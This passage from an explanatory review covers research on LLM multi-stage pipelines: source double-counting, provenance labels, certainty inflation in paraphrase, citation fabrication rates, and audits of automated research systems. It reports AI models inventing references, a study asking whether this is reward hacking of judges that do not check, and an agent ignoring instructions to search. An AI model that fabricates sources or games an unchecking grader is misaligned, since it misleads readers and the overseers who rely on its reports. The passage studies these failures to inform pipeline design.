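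The same gap appears with real medical papers, and in a model that did well on the links test. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical trials that each produced more than one paper. In one case, GPT-5.5 read a report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and in all 10 attempts correctly identified which of two other papers came from a different trial. In separate conversations, it judged the combined evidence after reading a second paper about STRIVE, and in all 5 attempts it marked that paper as independent corroboration. The results were the same for two other treatments.

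GPT-5.5 may have identified the shared trial only when a question pointed to it, or it may have interpreted "independent corroboration" as any further supporting paper. An instruction to group papers by trial would help in either case. On two further topics, this instruction reduced the error from 4 of 5 attempts to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted an independent trial as corroboration. The instruction did not help two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which made the error in every attempt. Each set of attempts used identical text on a handful of topics, so the experiment shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

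*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern with flawed statistical claims. Six models criticised a flawed claim when they saw it alone, but questioned it far less often when it was one of four sources. Their criticism in isolation is weak evidence that they can spot flaws, because they also criticised valid claims. Even so, a designer who tests a model on one claim at a time could overestimate how often it will question claims in a full set of notes.

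### Passing the judgment to the next stage

*LaunderBench* also tests a handoff between two model calls. The first reads the pages and writes a short briefing, and the second answers the question from the briefing alone. In some runs, the first call also fills in a label that gives the type of source, whether the value is verified, and the basis for that judgment. The source type can be "independent primary sources", "single unverified origin", "circular reporting" or "unknown". The table gives results for the 100 weak-origin scenarios.

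| Model | Recognised the weak origin when filling in the label | Called the claim established: briefing only | Briefing and the model's own label | Briefing and Claude Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it passed on only a prose briefing, 76 of the answers still called the claim established. When it added its label to the briefing, only 3 did, all in scenarios it had mislabelled. With labels from Claude Opus, which recognised all 100 weak origins, none of the four models called any of these claims established. They also accepted every control, so the labels had not simply made them more cautious.

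*LaunderBench* concludes that GPT-4o's judgment is lost in the handoff, but in its results the handoff added only four mistakes. GPT-4o called 72 of the weak claims established even when it answered while it still had the pages. It may have formed the judgment only because the label required it, since the prompt for the label asked where the claim came from and the prompt for the plain briefing did not. Under either explanation, a designer should have the reading stage state where a claim came from while it still has the sources, and then pass the answer on.

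The format of the label mattered little, provided that no model rewrote it. The main runs used JSON, while in another set a program put the same information in a fixed English sentence. With both formats, the four models called none of the 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 controls. When Claude Opus explained the claim's support in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the controls, because the explanations sometimes added unnecessary caveats. The models also followed a fixed label when a confident briefing contradicted it.

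These results come from favourable conditions. The prompt told the answering model to take the label into account, and each handoff contained only one claim. A literature review may contain hundreds of claims, and the experiment did not test whether models would apply each label to the right sentence. The label also had no option for a claim from a single reliable source that other pages repeat. This situation is common, and the released version covers it by adding a count of independent sources.

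### When following the label does harm

A model that follows labels this closely will also follow wrong ones. *LaunderBench* tested this with a deliberately poor labeller, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as resting on independent sources. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 cases with a correct one. The pipeline's reliability therefore depended almost entirely on the labeller's accuracy.

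A label does not have to be genuine to affect the stage that reads it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changed how much weight a model gave to evidence, even though nothing in the conversation authenticated the claim.

Accurate information about sources can also produce a bad answer. In the experiment with invented people, Metales and colleagues added a true note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, accepted none when given three copies and the note. If it had counted the copies as one report, its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. It also rejected every true claim about invented people, apparently because it treated the note as a warning. The forced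 choice between true and false was part of the cause. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so every time, which is reasonable for a claim with a single unknown source.

The small models' lack of response to the note may not contradict the perfect results in *LaunderBench*, because the two experiments gave the models different inputs. The note contained only a fact about the reports, and the model had to infer what followed from it. The *LaunderBench* label was a judgment of how well the claim was supported, and the prompt instructed the model to use it. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

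*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether telling a model to count each source once improves its estimates. In its artificial problems, which have known correct answers, two sources each send three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states how closely the reports from one source depend on one another, from independent to exact copies.

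Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start and all six reports say yes. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If all six are independent, the odds become

1.86⁶ ≈ 41 to 1

which is a probability of 98%. If each source's reports are copies, there are only two independent reports, so the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or 78%. Counting each source once gives 78% in both cases. It is correct for copies, but it discards real evidence when the reports are independent and merely share a source's name.

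Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems where the reports were independent. Their average squared error was almost zero without the instruction and rose by 0.044 with it, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies. These newer models obeyed the rule about sources, but the rule was too crude for the evidence. It would also be too crude for a second paper from a clinical trial, which adds information without adding another trial.

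A pipeline can remove exact copies before the model reads them, instead of relying on the model to interpret them. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which each false claim had one origin and ten copies. When phi4 was given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 33% of the false claims instead of 57%, and the share of true claims it accepted barely changed. The method depends on finding the copies, and a program that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article but none of the 600 versions that language models had rewritten. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81% to 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source.

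### Caveats lost in rewriting

A label can only restrain a stage that receives it. Scientific and medical writers often express a claim's status through words such as "may" or "suggests", which are easy to lose in a rewrite. Belem, Wu and colleagues asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). In one example, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

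Across the models and tasks, the rewrite expressed a different degree of certainty from the original in 12.5% to 75.3% of cases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the certainty of the two versions. People often disagree about such differences, but its judgments were closer to the average view of 129 annotators than a typical annotator's were.

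Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. The bias was stronger when the models worked on whole abstracts, where they raised the certainty of a claim 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. However, Belem and colleagues had not fully validated their measure for longer texts.

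A larger model did better at rewriting findings as news, where Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of sentences, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On medical paraphrases, larger models brought no consistent improvement. Telling models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes were split roughly evenly between increases and decreases in certainty, so the instructions removed the bias but left many individual errors.

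Explicit marks can also be lost. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often drop an "unverified" mark, and that later stages then trust the claim more. In a small test in *LaunderBench*, models called a claim established more often when none of the pages they received kept its caveat. Across 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so when every page kept the caveat. When only the origin page kept it, GPT-4o-mini did so twice and Claude Haiku never did. When the search returned only the confident copies, without the origin page, GPT-4o-mini did so 23 times and Claude Haiku 5 times.

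### Five stages with and without a record

If rewriting removes caveats, a pipeline could store them in a separate record that accompanies the claim. Cao and Dou tested such a record in November 2026 in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims from FEVER that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes and passed each through five model calls. Every stage had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, though none received new evidence or checked anything.

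In half of the runs, each stage received only the previous stage's text. In the other half, each stage received the claim with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return both as JSON. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters). Some runs used one model throughout, and others used five different models in a fixed order.

Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim in four ways:

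- An output preserves the meaning if it and the original claim each imply the other. A language model trained for such comparisons must give each direction a probability of at least 0.30, and the probability of a contradiction must be below 0.65.
- *Unsupported detail accretion* is the number of statements in the output that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports, divided by the total number of statements.
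- *Semantic drift* is 1 − cos(e(C₀), e(Cᵢ)), where C₀ is the original claim, Cᵢ is the output of stage i, and e converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two identical texts score 0.
- *Provenance preservation* is the share of outputs that contain valid JSON with a claim and correctly repeat the support status, source, evidence and history that the stage received.

The results below come from the runs with five different models.

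| Stage | Meaning preserved without a record | Meaning preserved with a record | Complete record returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen | 93.53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma | 90.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama | 79.27% | 100% | 99.67% |
| 4. Mistral | 41.60% | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| 5. Granite | 31.33% | 95.73% | 99.93% |

By the end, the record had raised the share of claims that kept their meaning from 31.33% to 95.73%, and had reduced unsupported detail from 0.590 to 0.029 and semantic drift from 0.194 to 0.007. In runs with a single model throughout, the share of claims that kept their meaning rose from 62.67% to 96.95%.

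The difference is large, but the record may have worked by encouraging the models to copy. The models received the claim in one field of a form and had to return the same form. Semantic drift was 0.000 in the first three stages, which suggests that the models usually repeated the claim word for word. Copying is useful when a stage only has to pass a claim on, though a program could do it better. A drafting stage, which the experiment did not include, has to combine claims and put them into new sentences.

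Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, so their experiment cannot show that the support status had any effect. A form with a field for the claim and nothing about its support might have preserved the meaning just as well. Much of the loss without a record occurred at the Mistral stage, where the share of claims with their meaning intact fell by 38 percentage points. Because the models ran in a fixed order, it is unclear how much of this drop was due to Mistral and how much to the text it received.

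Each stage's score for the record compares its output with what that stage received, so Granite's 99.93% does not measure how many records survived the whole pipeline. At most 64.60% of the runs can have kept a complete record throughout, because only 64.60% of outputs passed at the Mistral stage. The other 35.4% did not necessarily lose the claim's support status, since an output could fail because of invalid JSON or a mistake in the history.

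For status labels, the most important limitation is that the experiment measures how well outputs preserve a claim's meaning, which is different from how carefully they assert it. An output that repeats an unsupported claim word for word as fact gets a full score for meaning. One that says there is not enough evidence for the claim would probably score lower, because it doesn't imply that the claim is true. In the runs without a record, contradictions made up 20.67% of the final outputs, and some of them may have been corrections. Measuring restraint would require a last stage that writes for a reader, and a count of how often it presents the unsupported claims as established. *LaunderBench* measures this, but only for one claim and a single handoff.

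## How often do language models invent citations?

In the four-stage example, the false reference to Williamson entered the pipeline when a search stage found little and wrote an item from memory. How often models invent references depends on the model, the wording of the request, access to web search, and what researchers count as invented. Among 26 models tested without search in 2026, the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10% to 98%.

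In 2023, Walters and Wilder reported that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. The results below come from later models.

### Why references written from memory look real

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its training data contain a vast number of references, so it learns which surnames, journals and title phrases are common in a field. But the full details of an ordinary paper may appear in that data only a few times. The most likely continuation is often the true reference if the paper is famous, but if it is obscure, the model can still produce a likely title, likely authors and a likely journal, even if no single paper has all three.

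In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten small and mid-sized models list papers on about 100 topics in four fields. Titles given by only one model matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more models. Models tend to remember the same well-known papers but invent different ones. The real papers they listed had a median of roughly 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields generally.

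Training may also encourage guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and tests reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who doesn't check it. Naboulsi compared open models before and after *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions about obscure but real work, the estimated share of answers with a faulty citation (fabricated or unsupported) rose from 4.8% to 56.7%.

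Much of that rise may reflect models learning to give citations. Before post-training, they gave one in only 5% to 21% of their answers. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because proof would require changing the reward during training.

### Three kinds of error

| Error | Example | A check that it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | "Williamson, B. (2021). Education governance and datafication." | A check of the format |
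| The work exists, but some details are wrong | The right title and first author, followed by invented coauthors | A search for the title |
| The identifier belongs to another work | The title of a cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper | A test of whether the link opens |

The last two examples come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in any of four indexes, and 30.9% gave a real title with an identifier that led to the right paper. Another 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier for it, and the model declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

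Even the references in the 30.9% group were often wrong in detail. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was right and the others were invented. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

The line between an invented work and a real work with wrong details is blurry. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found titles that closely paraphrased real ones and author lists that recombined surnames from the field. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Naboulsi counts a reference with a real title but another paper's authors as fabricated, while Topaz and colleagues count it as verifiable if the identifier leads to the paper with that title.

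### Larger and newer models without search

Topaz and colleagues tested models released up to May 2026. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0% of its references, but it often got the authors wrong, so only 19.9% of its responses were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, 54.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%.

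For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were invented references and 31.8% were fully correct. The task was hard partly because 50 of the 69 passages had carried an invented reference when they were published, and some may have no obvious real paper to cite. In such cases, declining is the most useful response in a pipeline because it signals to the next stage that a reference is missing. Only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of the time.

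### An unmatched reference may still be real

Naser's March 2026 audit shows how much the result depends on the matching rule. A program compared 69,557 references with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored each reference from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. At the main threshold of 80, it matched 40,529 references, leaving about 42% unmatched. A reference with the right title, the wrong year and half the authors would score about 70, so it would count as unmatched even though the paper exists.

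| Model | Unmatched at a threshold of 80 | Unmatched at a threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
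| All ten | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold more than halves the overall rate and changes how the models rank. The resulting rate is probably closer to the truth. GPT-4.1-mini, using web search, checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and classified 71 of them as real. It also classified 8 of 75 lower-scoring references as real. Applied to the whole set, these results suggest that about 17% of the references did not correspond to real works. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and a language model did the checking.

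Zhao and colleagues kept doubtful cases separate. Four models answered 144 questions without search and produced 17,443 references, which a program compared with Crossref and Semantic Scholar using the score

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement on the year and v the similarity of the journal or conference. The program labelled a reference *existing* if s was at least 0.85, *unresolved* if it was between 0.60 and 0.85, and *fabricated* if it was lower or the search found no candidate.

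Zhao and colleagues then checked 100 references by hand and agreed with the program on 75. Of the 32 it had labelled existing, 31 did exist, and of the 33 it had labelled fabricated, 29 were fabricated. The unresolved label was much less informative. Of the 35 references with that label, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and 15 remained unresolved after the manual check.

References with middling scores were mostly real in Naser's sample but rarely confirmed as real in this one. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues' program used a more lenient measure to compare titles, which can give a high score to two different papers that share many title words. The checkers also differed, and GPT-4.1-mini may have accepted some references that a person would have rejected. A similarity score of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a pipeline that uses such scores needs a manual check of its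 own matching rule.

### How the request changes the rate

Zhao and colleagues gave each model the same questions under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for a paragraph with five references. Three others restricted the publication years, asked for a survey with eight references, or told the model not to claim access to its training documents, and the last combined all three changes. Each cell below gives the percentages of existing, unresolved and fabricated references, in that order.

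| Model | Baseline | Restricted years | Survey | No claims about training | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38 / 46 / 16 | 12 / 53 / 35 | 48 / 36 / 16 | 35 / 49 / 17 | 11 / 54 / 36 |
| GPT-4o | 24 / 48 / 28 | 2 / 53 / 45 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 18 / 51 / 32 | 1 / 54 / 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 / 56 / 37 | 1 / 60 / 39 | 4 / 53 / 44 | 5 / 56 / 40 | 1 / 61 / 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9 / 47 / 44 | 1 / 53 / 46 | 2 / 43 / 55 | 8 / 51 / 41 | 0 / 49 / 51 |

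Restricting the years lowered the share of existing references more than any other single instruction. The year ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so the models had to cite work that they had seen rarely or never. Fewer than 3% of their references fell outside the requested range, but very few of their references matched a real paper. A gate that tested only the dates would have passed nearly all of them. Asking for a survey raised the share of existing references for Claude Sonnet, which may have had more well-known papers to draw on, but lowered it for the two small models.

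Naser found a similar effect of recency. All ten models had more unmatched references when asked for recent advances (74.1% overall) than when asked for the most influential papers (55.0%). The direction of the difference is credible, but the percentages themselves are not, because both exceed the audit's overall rate of 42%. They must be based on a different count of references, which Naser does not explain.

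In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for at least two citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers with a faulty citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. This effect was 28 points larger than that of asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. But the measure counts any answer with at least one faulty citation, so it rises with the number of citations even if each one is as reliable as before. For example, if each citation has a 40% chance of being faulty, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one faulty citation (1 − 0.6²). Citations per answer rose from 0.87 to 1.48 across all the models, which probably explains some of the increase.

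When the prompt instead told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. A pipeline designer can easily add such an instruction if later stages accept answers without citations.

Naser also reports that no model cited anything unprompted and concludes that requests for citations cause the problem. The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because its "unprompted" instructions told the models not to cite papers.

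### What changes when a model can search

A model with web search can copy a title or address from a page it has found, but in most systems it still writes the reference itself and may fill in details from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chat agents mostly cited addresses returned by their searches, and that hallucinations occurred among both these addresses and those written from memory.

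*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited web addresses worked. If an address did not open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as a dead link if the archive had a saved copy and as invented if it did not. The results below come from answers to 100 research questions.

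| System | Addresses tested | Did not open | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
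| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These rates are far below those for whole references written from memory, but a reference with a working address can still be wrong. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages it never saved.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the URLs they cited, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. The difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary search systems. Its dead links outnumbered its invented ones, which suggests that it was citing pages from a slightly outdated index.

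A language model that can search the web can still get a reference wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliography entry for each. All three could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the entries, but only 50.9% of all entries were correct in every field (46.1% for GPT-5, 53.0% for Claude and 53.6% for Gemini).

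Most errors were omissions. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another paper or the wrong version. Accuracy fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the models still relied on memory after searching. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the scoring compared only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When all the surnames had to match, accuracy on the author field fell from about 91% to 80%.

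### How much a later correction repairs

Rao and colleagues gave language models a program that tests whether a web address works and let them revise their answers. On 435 questions, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. In a sample of 600 such addresses, 11% were dead, so the true rates after revision may be one or two percentage points higher. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work.

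For the bibliography entries, a separate program fetched each paper's record from library databases, and the model then revised its entry to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. Having GPT-5 and Claude call the same program while writing the entry worked less well and introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct fields.

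The comparison favours the separate step, because its program looked papers up by the web address or identifier stored in the test data. In the other version, the model had to find the identifier first, as it would in ordinary use. In the separate step, the model was also instructed to keep its own entry if the title differed from the one in the database. This protects a correct entry when the database returns the wrong paper, but it also preserves an entry for the wrong paper. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries had mostly been copied from another work, and the step fully repaired just two of them.

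### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 invent citations. The closest evidence is a test of factual questions by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

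The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting. In October's revised version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%.

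The low Gemini rates show that some current models usually decline to answer when they lack a fact. They may decline less often when a user or an earlier stage asks for a reference, since asking for citations made invention more common in the older models Naboulsi tested. A citation test of the new models would need to run with and without search and to report declined requests separately, because Claude Opus 4.8's low rate came partly from declining half of the requests.

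## How do invented citations get through automated research systems?

Some automated research systems produce whole papers by compiling a reading list, choosing an idea, running experiments, writing a draft and revising it after an automated review. If a language model invents a reference at any of these stages, the reference stays in the bibliography unless a later stage looks it up. How often this happens depends largely on where a system gets its references. In an audit of five systems running on the same language model, the share of references with no matching publication ranged from zero to 21%.

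### Five systems, one language model

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reported the audit in *ScientistOne* (May 2026). They work at Google and built one of the five systems audited, also called ScientistOne, so they were judging their own work alongside its rivals. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions, for a total of 15 papers per system and 75 in all. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

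To check the references, a program searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and Crossref for each one, and a language model compared each reference with the search results. People then reviewed every flagged reference and removed the false alarms.

| System | Where its references came from | Entries with no matching publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | The model's memory | 42 of 201 (20.9%) |
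| AI-Researcher | The model's memory | 21 of 222 (9.5%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | Database searches, plus a list supplied with the software | 3 of 196 (1.5%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Stored results of database searches | 0 of 159 |
| ScientistOne | Semantic Scholar records | 0 of 337 |

The two systems that relied on memory account for 63 of the 66 faulty entries. DeepScientist, one of the two, instructs its agent to find references through Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Crossref. The search tools were available, but the logs of all 15 papers show that the agent never used them while writing. An agent can ignore an instruction to search, but a program that rejects any reference without a database record prevents it from skipping the search.

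Some invented references are easy to spot. One has John Doe as its first author, and another has an identifier that ends in five zeros. Others look normal. AI-Researcher cited two different papers about a system called Prism, with different authors but supposedly from the same 2024 conference. It also cited two papers called CloudCast and two about EPLB. Prism, Cloudcast and EPLB are the names of tasks in the experiment, so the model probably made up a new source for its own assignment each time.

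The link between citing from memory and inventing citations is convincing because all the systems used the same model. The exact rates of invention are less certain because Meng and colleagues had to adapt the four rival systems to these tasks, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results. DeepScientist might also have followed its instructions to search if it had used another model.

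The zero for ScientistOne was also close to guaranteed, because the system takes its references from Semantic Scholar and the audit accepts any reference with a matching record there. A mistaken record in that database could enter a paper and still pass the audit. The audit's entry counts also seem low. Elsewhere, Meng and colleagues give an average of 55.3 bibliography entries per ScientistOne paper, or about 830 for 15 papers, compared with 337 in the audit. For AutoResearchClaw, the same calculation gives about 352, compared with 196. They do not explain the difference, so the audit may have covered only some of the entries.

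The audit does not show that ScientistOne avoids invented references better than AI Scientist-v2. If errors occur independently, finding none in 337 entries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, and finding none in 159 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.9%. The audit also tested only whether each cited work exists, so it does not measure how often citations fail to support the claims they accompany. People reviewed the entries that the program flagged but not the ones it accepted, and Meng and colleagues expect that the program missed some failures.

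### The reading list

Checking papers at the reading list stage can protect every later stage from invented citations. ScientistOne starts from two to four known papers and follows their citations in Semantic Scholar to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model narrows these to about 500, and the system then reads around 100 in full. An invented paper has no full text to download, so this requirement also screens out invented papers.

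*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a Google system that turns notes and experimental results into a paper. A model with web search proposes papers to cite, and a program looks up each one in Semantic Scholar. The program keeps a paper only if it finds a record with a similar title, an abstract and a date before a set cutoff. The drafting model may cite only the papers that remain.

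This gate would stop most purely invented titles, but it does not require an exact match. The program scores how similar two titles are by counting the letters that would have to change to turn one into the other. It accepts scores above 70 out of 100, and adds a bonus if the year matches. "Graph neural networks for traffic forecasting" and "Graph neural networks for weather forecasting" would score well above 70, although they would be different papers. If a model invented the first and the database contained the second, the gate could replace the fabricated citation with a real paper on another subject, which might not support the sentence that cites it.

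The system's prompt also requires the drafting model to cite at least 90% of the papers in the pool. The resulting papers average about 46 to 48 references, compared with about 14 for AI Scientist-v2, but the requirement leaves the model little freedom to omit a paper that turns out to be irrelevant.

Database searches often return too few references, which can lead a system to add citations from outside the database. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on an existing paper, and reports that Semantic Scholar alone often returned too few references. The system therefore starts from the existing paper's bibliography, which human researchers compiled, and adds to it through searches. This is much safer than filling the gaps from memory, provided that the inherited bibliography is correct.

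### One faulty entry in three papers

AutoResearchClaw can add a wrong citation to a paper because of a mistake in the hand-compiled file of important papers that comes with the software. It automatically adds entries from this file to any paper whose topic matches certain keywords. One entry reads "Sutskever et al. SGD with Momentum. ICML, 2013." No paper has that title. The entry refers to a real paper by Sutskever and colleagues from that conference, *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*.

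This entry's keywords, which concern optimization, matched all three of the system's papers on EPLB, a task about balancing work between parts of a language model, so the same faulty reference entered all three. The audit found no other faulty references in the system's papers. The citation was probably also irrelevant, since the Sutskever paper is about training neural networks.

Whether this reference counts as fabricated is debatable. Meng and colleagues counted it because no publication matches the title. But the authors, conference and year are right, and a reader who knows the field could find the paper quickly. Under a strict definition of fabrication, it is a real work with a wrong title, and AutoResearchClaw and the other two systems that used databases would have no fabricated citations.

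A consistent rule would also lower the count for AI-Researcher. Two of its flagged entries are for papers on real systems, JetStream and NetStitcher, and have the correct first author, conference and year but the wrong title. Without these two, its rate would fall from 9.5% to 8.6%, so the difference between citing from memory and citing from databases would remain.

How the error spread matters more than how to classify it. AutoResearchClaw can search several library databases, and a search for the title would have revealed the problem. But the software treated the file containing the entry as reliable, so it added the entry to papers without searching for it. An error in a shared file can affect every paper on a matching topic, whereas a model's error in one run usually affects only one paper. A developer could have caught this error by checking the file once before releasing it.

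### Ideas and experiments

An invented paper on the reading list can affect which idea the system chooses. The system may abandon a good idea because the paper seems to have solved the problem already, or build on a promising result that nobody actually found. Many systems search the literature at this stage to check whether an idea is new. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, searches Semantic Scholar for earlier work that resembles its idea. Such a search doesn't confirm that every paper behind the idea exists.

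Experiments are even less likely to expose an invented reference, because they test the system's code, not its bibliography. In the Google audit, DeepScientist's reported scores matched a fresh run of its code in 11 of 12 papers, the best result of the four rivals. Yet a fifth of its references were invented. AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references, but only 5 of its 12 scores matched. ScientistOne's scores matched in all 12 papers. The audit left the EPLB papers out of this comparison because their scores depend on the computer's speed.

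Requiring a system to run a method from each paper it claims to improve on could catch an invented paper, because the system would find neither a description of the method nor its code. Current systems often omit this step. When Miyai and colleagues submitted papers by an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist to a conference, reviewers complained that the papers compared the new method only with the one it was based on. Miyai and colleagues agreed, but they think today's autonomous systems can't reproduce other methods accurately. The automated reviewer in the Google audit also often flagged missing comparisons.

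### Evidence tags in ScientistOne

The drafting stage is where a model most needs references, because it has to support its sentences. ScientistOne therefore begins with a detailed plan of the paper, in which every factual claim carries an *evidence tag*. The tag identifies a specific item in the system's files, such as a line in the experiment log, a saved score or an entry in the bibliography. The system then works through five steps:

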